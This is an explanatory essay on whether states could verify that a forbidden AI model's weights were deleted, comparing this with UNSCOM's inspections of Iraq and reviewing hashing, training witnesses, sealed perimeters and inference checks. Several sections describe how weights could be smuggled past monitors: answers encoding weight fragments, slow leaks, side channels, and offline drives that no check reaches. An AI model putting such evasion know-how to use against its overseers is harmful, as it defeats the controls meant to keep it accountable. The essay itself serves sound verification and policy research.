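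Critics of the sanctions argue that Iraq had little to gain by cooperating. Resolution 687 tied the end of sanctions to disarmament, but in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that her government opposed lifting them automatically once Iraq had disarmed. She implied that they should last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power. The Arms Control Association judges that this effectively removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate. News reports that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes gave Iraq another reason to resist.

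This can't explain the original deception, since Iraq hid its weapons within weeks of accepting the resolution, six years before Albright spoke. It better explains why Iraq later did so little to repair the damage. An owner that expects punishment even if it convinces the verifier will probably not try hard to do so.

### What the inspectors and the invaders found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. In February 2003 Iraq began digging again at Al Aziziyah, the firing range where it said it had destroyed all 157 of its biological R-400 bombs. The IAEA (2003) reported that month that inspectors had watched workers open a pit and had examined the fragments. By 3 March the workers had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments.

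UNMOVIC accounted for 104 bombs from those excavations. UNSCOM had already found 24 at the same site, which brought the total to 128 of the 157, or 82%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. So twelve years after the destruction, Iraq could show that it had probably destroyed most of these bombs where it said it had.

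UNMOVIC still doubted that digging would settle the question. Different versions of the bomb had base plates that looked the same, so inspectors could not tell from a plate which version it came from. Nobody had verified how many bombs Iraq had made, so even recovering all 157 would not have ruled out the existence of more.

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in March 2003 that interviews could be another source of evidence where documents were lacking. Iraq had just supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction. His inspectors had asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and obtained 14. They left before they could talk to some of those who had helped destroy the anthrax. In his June briefing, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that inspections had ended on 17 March, two days before the war began. He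 also said that his team had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, though the team's long list of unresolved questions was no shorter.

The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country while it was under military occupation and many former Iraqi officials were in custody. In its final report, in September 2004, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no sign that it had kept any long-range missiles. The group was more cautious about biological weapons. It said Iraq appeared to have destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and 1992, but even with the country occupied, the group lacked the evidence to document that the destruction was complete.

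The group also found that one of the gaps in Iraq's account existed because scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to admit it to their own government. Their silence would have looked to UN inspectors much like an attempt to protect a hidden stock.

Iraq's claim to have destroyed its weapons was largely true, but some remained. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. Many were corroded, and they were not the active arsenal the invaders had expected. But they show how much an owner can lose track of, even after years of questions from inspectors. A single forgotten copy of a model would matter far more than a rusting shell, because it would still work as well as ever.

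### Erasing a model without a witness

Suppose a government discovers that one of its laboratories has trained a model that a treaty forbids. To avoid a scandal, it secretly has the weights erased in July. The following March, a rival learns of the training run, and the government admits everything. Electricity bills and chip records could confirm that the run took place, which nobody would dispute by then, but the government would have almost no evidence that it had erased the weights.

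When Iraq blew up weapons, the explosions left engines, base plates and chemical residues in the desert, and inspectors could match some of these remains to a supplier's serial numbers. An erased file leaves no such remains, and even the pieces of a shredded drive don't show what it held. Of Iraq's methods, melting is the most similar to deleting weights, and UNSCOM mostly failed to verify what Iraq had melted, even though inspectors had the ingots.

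Deleting model weights leaves some traces, such as access logs, a cloud provider's records and engineers' memories, but these are likely to disappear much faster than buried metal. A company may keep detailed logs for only months and reuse the erased drives within days. Iraq could start digging again after twelve years, but a developer that waited eight months might already have lost its best evidence.

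A developer that has already erased a model should therefore tell the verifier at once, leave the machines untouched, preserve every log and name everyone who took part, which is roughly the opposite of what Iraq did. It would be better still to delay the erasure until a witness is present. UNSCOM was highly confident in its figures for the weapons that Iraq presented for destruction, and less confident in those for the weapons that Iraq destroyed alone. A witness could confirm which file the developer erased and from which machines, but could not rule out a hidden copy.

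Tucker describes a pattern of "cheat and retreat" in Iraq's declarations, in which officials tried to work out what the inspectors already knew and then admitted roughly that much. As a result, the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. A declaration written this way will match the verifier's information whether or not it is complete, so the match is not evidence of honesty. A verifier that knows of three data centres where a model ran should therefore keep its knowledge of at least one of them secret until the developer has submitted its inventory. The photographs of Nibai were useful because Iraq had committed itself to a date before it knew they existed.

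If a developer is caught in a lie, the verifier has to ask why it lied, because a hidden copy is only one possible explanation. Some of Iraq's false statements protected banned equipment, but others hid past achievements or spared an official embarrassment. A laboratory might lie about when it erased a model because it had missed a deadline, or about who had used the model because the use was illegal. UNSCOM couldn't tell these motives apart from the outside, and a verifier of model weights would have even less physical evidence.

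Inspections also cannot remove a state's motive to leave doubt about whether it has disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, even while he needed the UN to believe that he didn't. A state that deleted every copy of a powerful model might likewise want its rivals to suspect that it had kept one, because the doubt would deter them without violating the agreement. The other parties would then have to judge a true claim from a government that partly wanted them to doubt it.

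## How much confidence combined evidence could give

A rival state can't prove that a deleted model is gone, but it can estimate the chance that a copy remains and lower that estimate when checks find nothing. Suppose it starts by putting that chance at 30%, then makes three checks, all of which find nothing. If a copy existed, interviews with engineers would reveal it 30% of the time, cloud providers' records 40%, and monitoring the developer's chips for signs of the model running 30%. These rates are invented for illustration.

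Imagine 1,000 developers in this position, of whom 300 have kept a copy. The interviews expose 90 of them and leave 210. The cloud records leave 126, and watching the chips leaves 88. All 700 honest developers pass as well, so 88 of the 788 developers that pass still have a copy, or about 11%. As a formula, if *p* is the starting probability and *m* is the chance that every check misses an existing copy, the new probability is

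*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*) = (0.3 × 0.294) / (0.3 × 0.294 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11

Three mediocre checks have cut the suspicion by almost two thirds. Getting it below 1% would take eleven independent checks, each with a 30% chance of finding a copy. The result also depends on the starting figure. A more suspicious state that began at 60% would end at 31% after the same three checks, about where the first state began, and neither state could prove the other's starting figure wrong.

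### A drive that none of the checks can reach

The calculation assumes that each check has a chance of finding any hidden copy. A copy on an offline drive doesn't appear in a cloud provider's records, and no chip is running it. If the only person who knows about it is determined to keep quiet, the interviews won't reveal it either, so none of the three checks has any chance of finding it.

Suppose that 200 of the 300 dishonest developers used such a drive. All 200 pass, along with about 29 of the other 100, so 229 of the 929 developers that pass have a copy. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a developer has a copy only from 30% to 25%.

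| Share of the 30% suspicion that concerns an offline drive | After the three checks | After unlimited further checks of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Close to 0% |
| One third | 18% | 12.5% |
| Two thirds | 25% | 22% |
| All of it | 30% | 30% |

The last column is more discouraging because repeating the checks doesn't reduce the suspicion that there are copies they can't find, so the overall suspicion can't fall below that level.

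Checks can also fail together in less obvious ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three monitor the chips, through security features built into them, taps on their network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The layers are designed to oversee activities that use thousands of chips for months. Treating them as largely independent is reasonable there, because such a project uses a lot of electricity and involves many staff. But the first three layers can't detect a copy of the weights on a drive that nobody plugs in. If only two people know about the drive, whistleblowing and interviews both depend on those two people, so the six layers together could provide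 little more evidence than one.

### Records that have to start with the training

A copy of the weights on an offline drive is easiest to detect while someone is making it, because the drive must then be connected to a machine that holds the weights. The verifier therefore needs records going back to the first day of training, before anyone could have made a copy.

The easiest such record to keep is a hash of every checkpoint, which the developer sends to an outside body when it saves the file. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, includes this among the rules that rival governments might agree on. For the hypothetical model with 90 daily checkpoints, the hashes would take up less than three kilobytes in total. When the developer deleted the model, the verifier could ask it to account for all 90 files, so the developer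 couldn't quietly leave out the one from day 80. But the hashes wouldn't show how many copies of each file existed.

A dishonest developer could also submit the hash of a junk file. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to detect this. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the snapshots. If the transcripts account for all the time the chips were working, the developer could not have used those chips to train a second model in secret. The proposal is meant to detect forbidden training runs. It does not address the copying of weights, which Shavit accepts may happen "undetectably" once a model exists.

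*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent prototype that fingerprints the weights after every training update and adds the result to a signed chain, in which changing an old entry would break the later ones. The software also repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. This made training take at most 19% longer on the largest model tested, which had 2 billion weights. The hypothetical model is 500 times that size.

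Liu and Sharma want to stop researchers from misreporting how they trained a model, so the chain certifies the training but doesn't track copies of the model. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with deliberately obscured software on the trainer's own machine. That assumption may be adequate for an academic leaderboard, but a government with skilled hackers is much harder to guard against.

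A similar signed chain could log every machine that sent, received or loaded the weights. The developer couldn't remove an entry later but could still never record one, so the log is only as reliable as the verifier's control over the building.

### Measuring what leaves the building

In Cankaya's design, the developer's chips sit inside a sealed perimeter. Guards, cameras or sensors track who enters and leaves and which equipment they handle. A network tap on every data link across the perimeter hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the developer has to produce data that match it, so it can't make up an innocent version. For a model that is only answering users, the perimeter could enclose as few as several hundred chips, but a training run might require sealing the whole cluster.

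This gives the verifier much better evidence about the moment when someone could copy the weights onto a drive. Suppose the perimeter would catch 80% of attempts to take out a copy, including on a portable drive. Of the 229 dishonest developers that passed the earlier checks, about 46 would remain, and the suspicion would fall from 25% to about 6%. The 80% is invented, like the other rates, and applies only if the perimeter was in place before the weights were worth taking.

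The perimeter can't be completely closed, because a data centre that serves customers has to send them answers. A server could hide fragments of the weights in those answers through its choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose rerunning the requests on a trusted server with the same random numbers and looking for answers that differ by more than normal computing errors would explain. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such monitoring can limit this channel but "cannot remove it". Some slow leaks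 in their tests went undetected.

A delay of 200 days might ruin a thief's plans, since a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. The delay is less reassuring if the developer is leaking the weights, because a popular model may run for more than 200 days and a state that wants a copy as insurance can wait. Rinberg and colleagues are also trying to protect an honest owner from hackers, so using their method in a deletion agreement would require the two sides to control the trusted server jointly.

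Data might also leave by radio, through the power lines or as sound. Cankaya thinks keeping these hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. The limit has to apply to the whole building, though, because a thousand machines each leaking at that rate could send out the model in about three months. If an encrypted copy of the weights is already outside, even a limit low enough to protect the weights may not stop the key from leaking, because a 32-byte key would take only a quarter of a second to send.

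Some of the parts are ordinary products, such as the network taps that stock exchanges use to record trading. But nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant device that Cankaya wants for removing hidden signals from network traffic, and tests of memory wiping for this purpose are at an early stage. The complete system is still a design, published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

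### Checking use instead of existence

A copy on a drive does little harm until someone runs it. Inspectors could therefore accept some doubt about whether a copy exists and focus on the chips that could run it. Barnett describes how they could look for forbidden tasks, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

Cankaya's design would allow both. Checking against an approved list would work roughly like this:

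1. The developer registers the hash of each approved model.
2. The network taps hash everything that enters or leaves the perimeter.
3. The inspector picks some of these hashes at random, perhaps months later.
4. The developer puts the matching traffic, and the model it claims to have used, into an isolated room on its own premises.
5. Three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the calculation.
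6. If they all get the recorded answer, the inspector learns only that the check succeeded.

If a hidden model produced the answer, the approved model should fail to reproduce it. AI chips can round numbers differently depending on how they group their work, so the developer also has to record how the work was grouped.

Random sampling is much more likely to catch a developer that regularly uses a hidden model than one that only copies the weights. If one answer in a thousand came from a forbidden model, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the data centre produced a million answers or a billion. But if the developer concealed the copying of the weights with a single false entry in a log of a million, 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

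A failed check wouldn't prove cheating, because a faulty chip or a software error could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya cites the overconfident judgements about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. In the draft, Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how an investigation would distinguish an error from a violation, but leaves that procedure for others to work out.

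### Why the small scale of use is a problem

Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a deployed model requires inspectors to know every place where it runs. They consider it promising to keep the weights inside one data centre with strong security and to monitor that data centre closely. MIRI likewise says that monitoring every copy may be possible if the weights stay secure in a small number of data centres. But both approaches assume that no copy exists elsewhere, which is what a deletion agreement has to establish.

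The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could hold a one-terabyte model, even if training it took tens of thousands of chips. Seven would be enough if the developer had compressed the weights to 500 gigabytes. A rule requiring monitoring of any cluster with that much memory would cover a standard server with eight H100s. Even this rule would miss ordinary servers with large memories, which could run the model slowly without any AI chips.

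Barnett accepts that containing a dangerous model would mean gathering and monitoring even small clusters that could run it, and thinks this "may prove prohibitively difficult". If states don't trust the monitoring of some chips, he suggests, as a last resort, switching those chips off and letting rival inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would prevent the chips from running a hidden model, but their owner couldn't use them for legitimate work either.

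How much small-scale use matters depends on the model. The hypothetical developer ran its service on 200 groups of chips, so a secret copy on one group could do only 0.5% as much work. That might be enough to help a few experts plan a cyberattack or design a weapon, though it wouldn't transform an economy or run a large military. Barnett worries in particular about models that can do AI research, because they could find ways to train dangerous successors with much less computing.

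Suppose the chance of a hidden copy is 25%, and monitoring would prevent or expose four out of five attempts to run it on a large scale. The chance of undetected large-scale use is then at most 5%, even though the verifier has learned nothing more about whether a copy exists. The same monitoring may do almost nothing to prevent or expose small-scale use. It also can't stop a state from leaving the agreement and loading its copy onto thousands of chips, though the other parties might notice.

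### What the experts disagree about

Barnett concludes that a successful system of restraint "most likely prevents the training" of catastrophically dangerous models, because verifying that they have been deleted is prohibitively difficult and controlling their use is much harder than controlling training. His argument applies only to such models, and he doesn't count existing models among them.

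Two large reports from 2025 reach more hopeful conclusions. Baker and colleagues find that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining their six layers, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them. The layers based on chips and external devices will probably be possible to evade until research advances substantially. Their four verification goals are to confirm that developers produced their models and outputs as claimed, confirm that these have the required properties, account for all use of known data centres, and rule out hidden ones. These goals don't include confirming that a finished model no longer exists.

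Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute aren't verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort, despite several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split large training runs among many small sites. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust to examine secret information. The six example agreements in their summary range from sharing AI chips to regulating AI weapons, and none involves deleting a model. But a claim of deletion is a negative claim, and their report lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of the field.

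These positions are compatible. The reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues mainly address what chips are doing, while Barnett's claim about deletion concerns files that may not be on any chip. His plan depends on the kind of monitoring the two reports describe, and he cites Baker and colleagues' work in support of it. Aaron Scher, who wrote the draft treaty with Barnett and others, is also an author of the Oxford report, which notes that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

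Researchers disagree more about timing. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues say data-centre rules can't be verified yet. They differ largely because they expect governments to allow different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, whereas Harack and colleagues assume armies and intelligence agencies will be using AI for secret work they won't want foreign inspectors to see.

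Barnett's conclusion is strongest for a model that would be dangerous even on a few chips, because neither the layered checks nor the monitoring of large data centres would reliably catch someone using it. It is weaker for a model that is dangerous only at large scale, because a rival that could watch nearly all the chips might accept a 6% chance of a hidden copy. But getting the estimate that low would require a sealed data centre under foreign supervision from the first day of training. States that had agreed to so much supervision could more easily use it to confirm that nobody was training the model at all.
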